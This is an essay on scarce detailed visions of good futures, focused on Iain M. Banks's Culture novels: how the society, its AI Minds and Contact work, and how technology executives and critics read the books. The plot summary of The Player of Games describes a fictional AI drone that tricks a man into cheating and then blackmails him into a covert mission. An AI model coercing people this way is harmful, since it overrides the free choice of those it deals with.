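# Good long-term futures in science fiction, and why the Culture novels have few detailed rivals

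## What counts as a detailed vision of a good future

Fiction about advanced artificial intelligence mostly describes futures that nobody would want. Machines exterminate people or help a government watch them, and writers often work these worlds out in detail. Detailed good futures are much rarer, and people who discuss what a good future with very capable AI would look like tend to name the Culture, an interstellar society in the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks.

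Banks published ten Culture books between 1987 and 2012. In them, humanoid people and AIs live together on spaceships and huge artificial habitats across the galaxy. Nobody needs money, and vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and habitats. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals for life after advanced AI, calls the series the most frequently cited example in fiction. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), named only two visions of utopia as successful today, the Culture and Star Trek. Readers often ask for more fiction "like the Culture novels". *The Culture novels as a dystopia* (2025) opens with one such request, then questions whether the Culture is a good future.

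Much of the evidence that good futures are scarce comes from people who looked for them. Karnofsky found that the main anthology of utopian writing drew nearly everything from fiction, and that most of the good societies in it were very old. He also attended the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where much of the talk was about dystopia. An organiser of a workshop on the world after advanced AI wrote in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* (2025) that there was "basically no plan or positive vision out there". The philosopher William MacAskill made the same complaint in January 2026 in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Six months later the essayist Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* that people cannot even picture AI going well.

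These are the impressions of well-read people, most of whom move in the same fairly small circle, and none of them counted books. MacAskill lists exceptions, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, which asks how life could have meaning once nobody needs to work. The shortage has also varied over time. Dystopias dominated the first half of the twentieth century, according to Peter Fitting's *A Short History of Utopian Studies* (2009), but the 1970s brought a revival of utopian writing in English, most of it published as science fiction, before interest swung back to dystopia in the 1980s. Hopes for AI shrank more recently. *Positive Visions for AI* (2024), by Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder, points out that early enthusiasts talked about colonising the universe, and that hopes became smaller as the technology came closer.

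So the claim that good futures are scarce is probably right, but how scarce they are depends on what counts as one.

### Basic terms

The word "utopia" comes from Thomas More, who in 1516 described a fictional society significantly better than the England of his day. Later authors have used such places to criticise their own society and sometimes, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Utopianism* (1998) explains, to give social reform a direction. Fitting reproduces definitions by Lyman Tower Sargent, a leading scholar of the genre, who defines a utopia as "a non-existent society described in considerable detail", whether good or bad. It is a eutopia if the author meant readers of the time to see it as considerably better than their own society, and a dystopia if the author meant them to see it as considerably worse. In everyday English, "utopia" means only the good kind.

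Sargent's definition of a utopia requires detail, so a slogan about a better world doesn't qualify. The society must be considerably better than the reader's own, but it can still have faults. Requiring a flawless society would rule out every example. Sargent uses the term "critical utopia" for a better society with difficult problems that it may never solve.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue aims that people would endorse. Nearly every story about a good future with a superintelligence assumes that alignment has succeeded, because a superintelligence with other aims could overrule everyone else.

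Post-scarcity is a condition in which material goods are so plentiful that nobody has to ration or pay for them. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that some goods stay scarce however rich a society becomes, above all status, because one person can move up a ranking only if somebody else moves down. Material plenty also would not settle a dispute between two religious groups that claim the same holy site.

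### What separates a goal from other writing about the future

A goal-state description is an account of a future society that someone could aim for, detailed enough to show how people live and who decides what. Plenty of writing about the future resembles a goal-state description but doesn't meet this definition.

Forecasts are the easiest to confuse with goals, since the two can look identical. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out several possible states of the world, including one with strong economic growth, widespread loss of jobs and little attention to safety. Officials wrote it to help policymakers prepare, not to present that scenario as a goal. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has written both kinds of document. Its *AI 2027* was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according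 to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. In July 2026 the group published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which its announcement calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". If the world turns out differently, the forecast was wrong, but the recommendation might still have been right and simply not been followed.

A policy proposal is about what to change now. Karnofsky excludes such proposals when he looks for utopias, along with plans for alternative communities today, because he wants pictures of a much richer and more knowledgeable world. The distinction is not always clear in practice. *AI 2040* contains a great deal of policy, such as joint American and Chinese control over the supply of AI chips, but Alexander, who helped write it, describes it as "not exactly a policy paper". Most of it is a transition account,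 the part of a vision that explains how the world gets from the present to the state described. The distant future, in which humanity spreads to the stars, is left to an epilogue and a supplement. According to Alexander, the team worried that policymakers in Washington would find discussions of how to share out galaxies too weird.

Other visions are lists of benefits. When the heads of AI companies describe success, they usually mention cured diseases, cheap energy, better education and general prosperity. These would all be very good, but MacAskill objects that AGI would transform society, so a picture of the present world with more money and better health leaves out most of what would be different. A list can include a cure for cancer without covering who controls the AI that found it, or what people do once AI does their jobs. Laine and Hinder's essay is also mostly a list, running from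 tax returns to the defeat of ageing, but it goes further than most. They consider how people without jobs would spend their time, and look for hints in French salons, the Victorian upper class and the Burning Man festival.

Plain optimism is the least useful as a goal, because a person can be very confident that things will go well without knowing what that would look like. Laine and Hinder direct this criticism at effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological growth. They agree with it about the value of growth and energy, but complain that its picture of the future seems to stop at billion-dollar AI start-ups.

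### Good, specific, plausible

*UtopiaBench*, a proposal for ranking descriptions of future societies, uses three tests. A description is good if people would want to live in the society, specific if it says how things work there, and plausible if such a society could happen. Some invented examples show that passing any two of these tests is fairly easy.

A story might describe a town in 2090 where everyone works ten hours a week. A council chosen by lot sets the rota, a clinic can make any medicine by the same evening, and the town's AI posts its reasons for each decision on a board in the square. In sixty years no resident has envied a neighbour or disputed a ruling. Many people would like to live there, and the story explains how the town is run. But it fails on plausibility, because the town only works if its residents don't behave like real people.

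Suppose someone writes that by 2090 AI has ended poverty and most disease, and that people everywhere are free to live as they choose. This vision is good and plausible, but it has almost no specifics. The writer doesn't say who owns the machines, or what happens when two groups in the same valley choose incompatible ways of life.

In a third account, one company owns the AI that does almost all the work. The company pays every adult an allowance on the first of the month, and its nine board members appoint their own successors. Household assistants report anyone who tries to organise a rival. Readers can easily see how this society works and how it might come about, but it fails as a vision of a good future because hardly anyone outside the board would want it.

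People can still disagree about how these tests apply, particularly about whether a future is good. One reader of *UtopiaBench* objected that elaborate utopias are pointless if future technology can edit what minds enjoy, since the best outcome would then be for almost everyone to sit in permanent, unvarying bliss. Other people would find that future horrifying. Describing a future in detail doesn't settle this kind of disagreement, but it does make it explicit.

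Plausibility is ambiguous, because a society might be able to exist and last even though nobody knows how to reach it. One reader wanted every entry to attempt an answer to how alignment gets solved and how the world avoids extreme concentrations of power, and another suggested attaching dates so that gaps in the story would show. A third disagreed strongly, arguing that if a description convinces people that one possible future is better than another, they can use it to make plans before anyone knows how to get there. It seems best to treat whether a society could work as part of its plausibility, and whether anyone can say how to reach it as a separate question about the transition account. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that most positive visions lack a transition account, so strictly requiring one would exclude nearly everything, including the Culture.

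Visions also differ in how much they decide in advance. A destination vision, such as Banks's, describes a particular end state. A framework vision describes rules under which many ways of life can coexist, and usually relies on an exit right, a person's enforceable freedom to leave one community for another. It can specify these rules in detail but describe almost nothing of daily life. A waypoint vision describes an intermediate state from which people could later choose well. Its supporters worry mainly about lock-in, the point after which nobody can change a society's values or rulers.

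### Why people want such descriptions

The most practical reason is that a goal lets people plan backwards. As *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* puts it, "you can't navigate by negation alone", because an enormous range of futures would avoid catastrophe. MacAskill gives the example of choosing whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or to slow down and first invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. A list of dangers does not settle that choice, because the answer depends partly on what future society is aiming for.

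People do plan backward from the future, though not always from a goal. In July 2026 the Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* workshop gathered 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations in Washington. They mapped two very different possible scenarios for AI and worked back to the actions worth taking that year. This is enough for deciding how to prepare, but deciding which future to bring about requires judging which one is better.

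Another reason is that avoiding disaster may secure only a small part of what is possible. MacAskill gives a numerical example in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). Suppose there is an 80% chance of getting through this century without losing nearly everything of value, and that the future after that would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best. Removing all risk of disaster would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving future as good as it could be would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

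The result depends nearly entirely on the two starting numbers. With a 99% chance of survival and a future 1% as good as it could be, the ratio is 9,801, but if both figures are 50%, it is 1. MacAskill says the first pair is close to his own view, and concedes that improving an already good future may be harder than preventing a disaster. The argument shows that the difference between an acceptable future and an excellent one could matter a great deal, but not that anyone should write a utopia. MacAskill himself thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to one particular vision today.

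The last reason is motivation, since thinking constantly about catastrophe paralyses some people, and a picture of something worth having may keep them at work. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) provides some experimental support for this in three studies of how thinking about an ideal society affects people's engagement with their own. In the first, people more given to utopian thinking also reported more desire to change their society, more criticism of it, and more use of the imagined society as compensation. In the second, prompting participants to think about a utopia consistently raised their intentions to criticise and change their society. The third found evidence that this happens because people first imagine the ideal and then compare the present with it.

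People don't always act on their intentions, and imagining an ideal society for an experiment differs from reading a novel about one. The kind of utopia probably matters too. *Greens or space invaders* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) compared two common types, ecological and science-fictional, and it was the ecological utopia that participants associated with other good qualities such as warmth.

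## How the Culture is supposed to work

Banks invented the Culture while planning *Use of Weapons*, a novel about a gifted and deeply damaged mercenary called Zakalwe, whom he wanted to be fighting for the right side. He told Publishers Weekly in *The Broadest of Canvases* (2012) that he finished the first draft in 1974, aged 20, and that the Culture grew from the need to give Zakalwe employers who were "the demonstrably good guys". He was also reacting against the science fiction he was reading. In a 2010 email interview, which Roberts (2014) published in Strange Horizons, he called British work a bit miserable and American work too right-wing. He expected to use the society once, but he kept adding other ideas to it.

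*A few notes on The Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains how the society works and describes ordinary life there more directly than the novels do. Banks said in an interview (*In conversation with David Conyers*, 2011) that tens of trillions of people having a brilliant time would be boring to read about, so he set his stories at the edges of the society, where things go wrong.

### Why living in space weakens states and companies

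Banks starts with the idea that people are much harder to control once they live in space. On a planet, power depends on territory, and a state or company can surround a breakaway town, usually with a larger force. A ship or habitat has to be almost self-sufficient, so a blockade does little to it. An attack could easily kill everyone aboard, but the government would then lose whatever the habitat would have produced for it. Massacres also create more rebels. Banks's rule of thumb is that a regime that kills a hundred rebels will face two or three hundred by the end of the day.

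He concedes that this is where the Culture's history could most easily have gone the other way, and he assumes that the rulers have sometimes won. But he expects the opportunity to come round again, and the rebels need to win only once. If each revolt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The calculation works only if a rebel victory is permanent and no regime achieves lock-in, which would prevent further revolts.

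The other half of the argument is about life inside a habitat, where people depend on one another and on their machinery to stay alive. Banks thinks that generations of this would change how they treat property and each other. Each habitat would be tightly knit, while relations between habitats would be casual, an arrangement he calls "socialism within, anarchy without". He believes this would happen whatever kind of society first went into space, but he doesn't explain what would stop whoever controlled the air supply from becoming a dictator.

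The Culture began about nine thousand years before the stories, when ships and habitats belonging to seven or eight humanoid species formed a loose federation. They needed each other's support to stay independent of the states and businesses they had come from.

### An economy that nobody needs to name

Banks believed that a planned economy could be more productive than a market and morally better, an opinion he knew was very unfashionable in 1994. He compares the market to evolution because in both, everything is tried and what works survives, with no foresight. He also objects that a market cannot distinguish between unused material and suffering people. Planners, in his view, can choose long-term aims and direct effort towards them. But he says the mass of citizens must continually take part in choosing the goals and drawing up the plans, which never happened in real planned economies,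 according to him.

Banks describes the Culture's economy as so much a part of society that it is "hardly worthy of a separate definition". What people can have is limited only by imagination, philosophy, good manners and a taste for avoiding waste. Banks told The Courier, in *Author Iain M Banks on latest Culture novel Surface Detail*, that having money would be a sign of poverty there, since people with enough of everything don't need it.

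A few things are still scarce in the Culture. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a famous composer is about to give a premiere in a stadium with limited seating. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, a 2009 essay by the critic Alan Jacobs in The New Atlantis, describes how people try to get tickets by inviting acquaintances they can't stand to dinner, and even agreeing to go camping with them. The AI that runs the place is charmed that they have reinvented trade.

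Even a society of leisure needs someone or something to do the work. Banks's answer is that machines can do every job while remaining well below the level at which they might become conscious. A computer that runs a whole factory would seem stunningly sophisticated to people today, but the Culture's AIs regard it as a glorified calculator, no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. When Roberts asked what stops the Culture from being a utopia for some at the expense of others, Banks replied that nobody could find any downtrodden masses there. The machines that do the dirty work cannot suffer or get bored.

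Some jobs do need intelligent supervision, which humans or drones can provide. Drones are floating robots with their own personalities and the same rights as humans, and they are usually a little cleverer. Banks wants supervision to feel like a good game. Some of it exists for the benefit of whoever is doing it, since he thinks the Culture can adjust the amount to match how much its members want to do, because people hate feeling useless as well as exploited.

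All this assumes that a machine can be capable enough for any job without being conscious. Banks stipulates this, and the Culture's claim to exploit nobody depends mostly on it.

### The Minds

A Mind runs each starship. Banks compares the Mind to a brain and the rest of the ship to the body that supports and carries it. Each large habitat also has a controlling AI, often a Mind, which manages transport and manufacturing, directs traffic and answers questions. Humans aren't needed to run any of this. Banks told Conyers that a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about. In the essay he ranks the humans and drones aboard a starship "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

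The Minds look after people partly because of their design and partly because of the history they share with people. Other AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for nearly all of its history. They leave a new AI's character mostly open, but they make it want to live, have experiences and understand things, and they make it enjoy its own thinking. The Culture developed AI at about the time it moved into space, where people and machines first worked together just to survive. Once survival became easy, they turned to moral aims. People also give the Minds something to do, which Banks mentioned to Conyers as a reason for the Minds to live.

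Banks thinks it quite possible that real AIs would help to further the aims of the civilisation they came from, and adds that their designers may be able to make this more likely. But he accepts that they might refuse to have anything to do with the humans who created them.

He is more confident that they wouldn't want to fill the universe with themselves. A von Neumann machine builds copies of itself, which build more copies, until something stops them or the raw material runs out. Banks thinks this would be boring. He says interest comes from learning something you didn't know, so a universe full of identical copies would contain nothing for an intelligent machine to enjoy. He suspects that only humans are frightened of such machines, because we half understand the obsession. Outbreaks do occur in the Culture's galaxy, probably by accident, and more rounded intelligences deal with them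 by altering the machine's software a bit and trying to make friends.

This is a reasonable account of why a curious AI would leave the galaxy varied. It doesn't explain why the AI would be kind, since people are also curious about animals they dissect. The kindness has to come from the design, and Banks never describes how the first designers achieved it. A few of the Culture's AIs do turn out to have serious personality problems, and the Culture lets them choose between cooperative redesign, a more limited role and supervised exile.

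### How thirty trillion people live

The Culture has about thirty trillion people. Very few live on planets, some live on ships or in hollowed-out asteroids, and most live on Orbitals. An Orbital is a ring about ten million kilometres in circumference that circles a star, with land, sea and air on its inner surface. It spins once a day, which provides both gravity and the cycle of day and night.

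The apparent gravity on a spinning ring equals its radius times the square of its rotation rate. To have Earth's gravity and a 24-hour day, the ring has to be about 3.7 million kilometres across, which is close to Banks's rough figure of three million. He admits that it would need materials far beyond anything realistic today, and that the strength of atomic bonds may make such a structure impossible.

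Orbitals provide far more living space than planets for the same mass, because nearly all of a planet's mass is underground. Banks calculates that the mass of the Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface area and room for perhaps 50 billion people. At that density, the Culture's whole population would fit on 600 Orbitals, which would take 40% of the Earth's mass. The Culture would use loose comets and asteroids rather than break up a planet, and an ordinary solar system nearly always has enough of them for at least one Orbital, so people have little reason to fight over land.

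The surface looks like countryside. Most of the machinery is out of sight, with factories inside the hollow mountains and fast transport running through the vacuum on the underside. Even an isolated house has its own shaft down to the transport system. Banks told Conyers that he based this arrangement on how enormously rich and powerful people had chosen to live throughout history. They seemed to want plenty of space and an unspoilt view, but with the connections of a city.

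Culture humans look much like us, but they have inherited thousands of genetic changes that protect them from hereditary disease, help them recover from severe wounds and let them switch off pain. Most also have drug glands, which on command release chemicals into the blood that alter mood or the senses, without addiction or unpleasant after-effects. People can also change sex, which takes about a year, and consistently wanting to is enough to start the process.

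Banks cheerfully admits that some of this is wish fulfilment, but he also gives the drug glands and sex changes a social purpose. If the Culture treated men better than women, more and more people would choose to be men, and the visible imbalance would create pressure for reform until the numbers evened out. Similarly, if most people chose to spend most of their time drugged, that would be a sign of something badly wrong with ordinary life. He thinks such corrections brought the society to a rough steady state thousands of years before the stories.

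People usually live for 350 to 400 years, and for about 300 of them they have the body of someone in their mid-twenties or a little older. Anyone can be female for a while, and by convention each person gives birth to one child. That is exactly enough to replace the population, although Banks says it grows slowly in practice. A typical child lives in a large, loosely related household, with a mother, perhaps a father, many aunts and uncles, and probably no brothers or sisters.

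Most people accept death when it comes and think it gives shape to a life. At the most common kind of funeral, friends gather while a drone transfers the body into the core of the local sun. But nothing in the Culture is compulsory, including death. Some people choose biological immortality, and others have their personalities copied into machines. Others go into Storage, a long suspended sleep, and ask to be woken in a century or when something really different happens.

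People fill the time with parties, sport, travel, games and lifelong education. They also make art, though only as amateurs. Banks told Roberts they do it for their own satisfaction, since they know almost any Mind could do it better. New inventions rarely change daily life, and families may pass an aircraft down through several generations. Banks thought people used to constant change might find the Culture either extremely peaceful or rather disappointing.

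### Crime and politics

The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people enforce them by not speaking to offenders, not inviting them to parties and publishing sarcastic anonymous stories about them. Anyone can get another copy of any object, so property has only sentimental value and theft makes little sense.

Violence still happens occasionally. The worst crime is murder, defined as irreversible brain death for a human or total loss of personality for an AI. The Culture offers the murderer treatment and assigns them a slap-drone, which follows them for the rest of their life to make sure they never kill again. People who are violent but haven't killed anyone get milder versions. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the main character explains the system to a foreigner and adds that people with slap-drones don't get invited to many parties. Crimes are also hard to commit secretly because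 everyone carries a terminal, a communication device linked to the local AI.

People who want to rule others are harder to accommodate. The Culture diverts most of them into elaborate games, many in virtual reality, where they can be emperors without hurting anyone. Someone more determined might acquire a starship and set off to become the god of some backward planet, but the Culture's representatives will follow and prevent any harm. People can also leave for good and join another civilisation, but they lose access to the Culture's technology, and its representatives make sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals.

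The Culture makes collective decisions by referendum. Generally anyone can propose a ballot on anything at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. If an issue concerns only part of a habitat, the vote is limited to those who can reasonably claim to be affected. The local AI usually carries out the result. Humans help on a rota, mostly as go-betweens, and the Culture tries hard to keep power away from anyone who wants it. Starships are less democratic, because the ship is the body of the AI that runs it. Banks says that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests ask for more parkland or a detour to look at a supernova.

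The largest vote in the series was on whether to fight the Idirans, a powerful religious empire that was conquering its neighbours. The Culture's ships and habitats voted separately, and the majority chose war. The minority declared itself neutral and became known as the Peace faction. Many of its members never rejoined, because the majority wouldn't promise to give up force in future. The vote didn't bind the losers, which is hard to imagine in a country with borders but fits Banks's argument about self-sufficient habitats.

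### Contact, Special Circumstances and Subliming

Contact is the organisation that finds and studies other civilisations, then decides whether to interfere with them. Its largest ships are several kilometres long and carry millions of inhabitants. Each of these ships holds everything the Culture knows and can make anything the Culture makes. Contact is only a small part of the Culture, and most citizens rarely meet one of its ships.

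According to an appendix to the first novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the one desire the Culture couldn't satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless". People who have everything can still feel that they contribute nothing, and knowing that Contact does good works on their behalf is supposed to help. Banks compared the Culture at its worst to the lady of the manor taking a basket of food to poor villagers, except that the Culture didn't cause the poverty it relieves.

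Special Circumstances, which employed Zakalwe, is the part of Contact that does the spying and dirty work. In *Iain M Banks’ Universe*, the novelist Francis Spufford (2013) called its agents the Culture's "far-from-stainless corps of meddlers". In *Use of Weapons*, an agent tells Zakalwe that her organisation works where the normal rules of right and wrong break down. He replies that this might sound like an excuse for bad behaviour, and she concedes that perhaps it is.

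The Culture uses statistics to defend its interference in other societies. Banks told Roberts that from the beginning the Culture had to be able to prove, rather than just assert, that interfering generally did good. Some interventions still go wrong. In the history behind *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly encouraged a movement for equality among the Chelgrians, a species with a very strict caste system, and this led to a civil war that killed billions. Banks answered that the Culture admitted its mistake and added it to the statistics, which made later interventions more cautious. He didn't think any method would work every time.

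Civilisations as advanced as the Culture can also Sublime, which means leaving the material universe for an existence as pure energy in other dimensions. Banks insisted to Roberts that this is physics within the stories and has nothing to do with religion. Whole societies usually go together. In *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), the last of the novels, a people called the Gzilt are preparing to leave, and about 99.9% of them do. The Culture could go too, but has decided to stay for now and improve the material universe. Banks described Subliming as ultimately a selfish act. A month before he died, he still described the Culture as determined to keep going, according to Gizmodo's *Iain M. Banks explains why the Culture will never end*.

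### An example: *The Player of Games*

Many of these arrangements appear together in the second novel. Jernau Morat Gurgeh lives on an Orbital and is one of the best board game players in the Culture, but he is bored. He complains that foreigners make their games important by betting on them, while people in the Culture have nothing to bet with. He has everything that a post-scarcity society can provide, and one result is that nobody loses anything when he wins.

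Special Circumstances asks Gurgeh to make a long journey, but won't tell him more unless he agrees to go. While he hesitates, a drone called Mawhrin-Skel persuades him to cheat in a match to get a perfect win, which no one has achieved before. The drone says that Special Circumstances threw it out because of its unstable personality, one of the occasional failures that Banks allows for in the design of AIs. Gurgeh doesn't get the perfect win, but the drone has recorded the cheating and threatens to reveal it unless he accepts the mission and gets the drone its old job back. Gurgeh has no money to lose and has broken no law, but his society punishes people through their reputations. He accepts because his reputation as a famous player would suffer if everyone knew he had cheated.

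Gurgeh travels to the Empire of Azad, a cruel and hierarchical state that holds a huge tournament of a game also called Azad. The players' results decide their rank and careers, and the winner becomes emperor. The game is complex enough for people to express their political beliefs in how they play, and the empire treats the outcome as proof that the right people are in charge. Gurgeh has two years to learn the game on the way.

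The Culture's language, Marain, affects how Gurgeh plays. Minds invented it to encourage its speakers to think in certain ways, and a drone travelling with Gurgeh notices his personality changing as he speaks the local language instead. After he goes back to speaking Marain for a while, he begins to play "as the Culture", spreading authority across the board without a hierarchy. He reaches the final against the emperor, who realises he is losing, tries to kill Gurgeh, and dies when a shot from his own weapon bounces off Gurgeh's drone.

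The empire collapses without further help after a complete outsider beats its rulers at the game that was supposed to justify their rule. The drone explains to Gurgeh that this was the plan from the beginning and that he was used to carry it out. It doesn't tell him that it was also Mawhrin-Skel, in disguise, and had set up the blackmail. Readers learn this in the last lines.

The story closely follows the essay in many details, but it also shows how a rule against compulsion works when very clever machines want something done. Special Circumstances arranges matters so that Gurgeh agrees to go, and never orders him to. The referenda that settle questions at home play no part in the decision, because the plan is secret even from Gurgeh, who carries it out.

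### What Banks thought of it himself

Banks had no doubt he would like to live there. In a 2008 CNN interview, quoted by Jacobs, he called the Culture "my secular heaven". He added that it was his own ideal society and that he hadn't surveyed anyone else about theirs. He told Roberts that he had tried to present the opposite view in *Consider Phlebas*, where the Culture looks like the villain at first, but that on the whole he probably endorsed the Culture's outlook too much.

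Banks was much less hopeful that humans could build the Culture. He often said that people might be too stupid and aggressive, and that we would probably have to change our genes first, perhaps beginning with any that cause xenophobia. We would also have to create AIs and then let them be themselves, which he called "another big ask". He distinguished the Culture from what he called a practical utopia, a society at any level of technology that is run for everyone's benefit and does the best it can with what it has. He thought even hunter-gatherers could manage that in principle, but that humans as we are probably wouldn't.

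Yet in the same interview he said he was optimistic about the long term. His reasons were that humanity had got this far despite its behaviour, that more people than ever were living fairly happy lives, and that AIs smarter and more decent than us might help. He thought we might stumble into utopia without planning it. His two answers aren't fully consistent, and he seems to have been content with that.

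Banks told GamesRadar in *INTERVIEW Iain M Banks, Part One* that a galactic civilisation resembling the Culture was "vanishingly unlikely", and that he was exploring how people might behave if they ever lived without scarcity. He told Conyers that the Culture was "more of a symbol, not a blueprint". He also said that he had so far resisted explaining how it became both so powerful and so decent. The 1994 essay describes the conditions that let the first habitats break away, but Banks said only that the rest of that history was much more troubled than the Culture's later manner would suggest.

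## Why the Culture became the usual example

The Culture was the standard utopia in science fiction well before technology billionaires began to praise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, discussed it in *Amputation of Destiny*. The essay was part of a series, which he indexed in January 2009, on what would make a future worth living in. He observed that if anyone brings up science-fictional utopias with a reasonably well-read audience, somebody will mention the Culture, so "Iain Banks is the one to beat". He had serious objections to the Culture, mostly because the Minds take over the leading role.

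Ordinary fans had also written about the Culture at length. In the same year, Jacobs noticed that Wikipedia's main article on the Culture was about nine thousand words long and linked to more than thirty other articles about Banks's invented world. The article on Jane Austen was a little shorter, although she has far more readers.

### What technology executives take from the books

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the Culture most directly as a picture of where AI could lead. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects his remarks from 2018 to 2023. He called the books "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future", and singled out *Consider Phlebas* and *The Player of Games*. *Consider Phlebas* is a slightly odd choice, since its main character fights the Culture because he thinks its machines rule it.

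Hassabis seems to regard some questions that Banks answered for the Culture as still open. In a July 2026 post, which Reece (2026) quotes, he asked what economic models would help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world, what values people would want to live by, and what would give them meaning and purpose.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a bolder claim in the two paragraphs about the Culture that end *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the good that AI could do. daHIFI (2024) reproduces the main passage in *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. Amodei thinks the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" because they are the sum of a huge number of small decisions, each with clear moral force, that tend to bring people onto the same side. He argues that fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy build on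 one another in a way that destructive impulses often don't. He expects them to lead eventually to democracy and the rule of law, at least as a statistical tendency, and thinks AI could get us there faster. Boucher and McAvan describe this as a claim that the Culture wins by using AI to bypass competition and violence, but in the passage Amodei attributes the Culture's success to its values and says AI would only speed up the process.

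Amodei's example is *The Player of Games*, which doesn't support his argument very well. Gurgeh does well by playing as the Culture would, but he had to be blackmailed into playing. A decent society wins, but with the help of an extremely capable intelligence service. Besides, a novelist can make any set of values win.

The investor Albert Wenger had a different worry about the same passage. In *Machina Deus* he read Amodei's essay as a longing for machine gods who would solve our problems, and warned that gods may be impossible to get rid of once someone has called them. Amodei has since written about the dangers of the transition in a 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He recalls a film scene in which a woman says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself, and he wishes we had the answer. The Culture novels don't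 provide one, because Banks never properly described how the Culture made that transition.

Elon Musk is the Culture's most conspicuous fan. In June 2018 he described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" (Tobias Carroll, *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, Literary Hub, 2025). He has named several SpaceX craft after Culture ships, and his family office shares its name with the novel *Excession*. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that his ideas about the impact of AI came straight from Banks, according to the historian Niall Ferguson (The Free Press, August 2026).

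Xi Chunying (2026), in *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟*, a Chinese commentary on the interview, describes Musk's forecast that digital intelligence will do the thinking and robots the physical work, so people will have jobs only if they want them, and that money may no longer matter by 2036. Xi objects that when a company replaces ten workers with one person who manages AI agents, the savings usually go first to its profits and share price, so people who own no part of the machines may gain very little. Banks's Culture also has robots and no need for money, but it avoids this problem because it has no shareholders or other owners.

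The evidence about the others is weaker. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite", but he was discussing Amazon's attempt to turn the Culture novels into a television series, so he had a commercial reason to praise him. Mark Zuckerberg picked *The Player of Games* for his reading list in 2015. Neither the remark nor the choice shows whether the man would want to live in the Culture or build it. Boucher and McAvan's abstract also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI as a declared reader, but the paper's only evidence comes from commentators who associate OpenAI's plans with the series. So of the six men who usually appear in articles on this subject, only Hassabis, Amodei and Musk have clearly used the Culture to say something about the future of AI.

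### Joseph Heath's darker explanation

The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), also thinks the Culture has a winning strategy, but for reasons Amodei probably wouldn't welcome. Heath explained in *On Iain M. Banks* that he decided to write the essay when Banks announced he was dying, and then struggled to get it published.

He begins with the purpose cultures have served. A society under constant military threat will celebrate courage, and one with factories and fixed shifts will value punctuality. Such values help a society feed and defend itself, and that need limits what its culture can be like. In the past, cultures mostly spread because their institutions worked. Europeans kept studying Roman law and Latin for centuries after Rome fell, largely because Rome had run the most successful empire they knew.

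Heath thinks this kind of competition is ending. Over the past century nearly every country has adopted some mixture of markets and bureaucracy, so the big modern cultures don't differ much in how well their institutions work. They now compete on how well they spread. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of a meme, a piece of culture that gets copied from person to person. A chain letter, for example, does nothing useful for its recipients, but it keeps circulating because enough of them have a reason to pass it on.

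Banks takes the trend to its limit. With scarcity and most crime gone, people in the Culture no longer need values that help them grow food or win battles, so their values can be anything at all. Heath argues that if many such cultures compete across a galaxy, the most contagious will win, meaning the one that appeals most to humanoid tastes. In his view, the Culture is the one that wins, because it offers long healthy lives, unlimited sex and drugs without hangovers.

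The Culture spreads through Contact. Contact's agents think they are helping the good side, but the side they help is always the one that shares the Culture's values, including its belief in rights for machines. To an outsider, the Culture is turning every society it meets into a copy of itself. Some of Banks's characters notice this. In *Use of Weapons*, one warns Zakalwe that the Culture may be less disinterested than it claims, and that it seems to think machines should run every civilisation.

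Heath also explains why the Culture can't stop intervening in other societies. Everything people do in the Culture is a hobby, which they can enjoy but also give up without much changing. They can also change almost anything about themselves, so they have few fixed facts on which to base a choice. Heath thinks modern liberal societies already have a mild version of this problem, and that some people deal with it by making freedom their cause and trying to bring it to others. In the Culture, Contact does this for everyone. Heath uses this to explain the war with the Idirans, which killed more than 851 billion beings. Neither side threatened to wipe the other out, but defeat would have destroyed the loser's reason for living.

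He ends by comparing the Culture to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet. He says Banks's trick is to get readers to sympathise with the Borg, and to suggest that people in modern liberal societies already belong to it.

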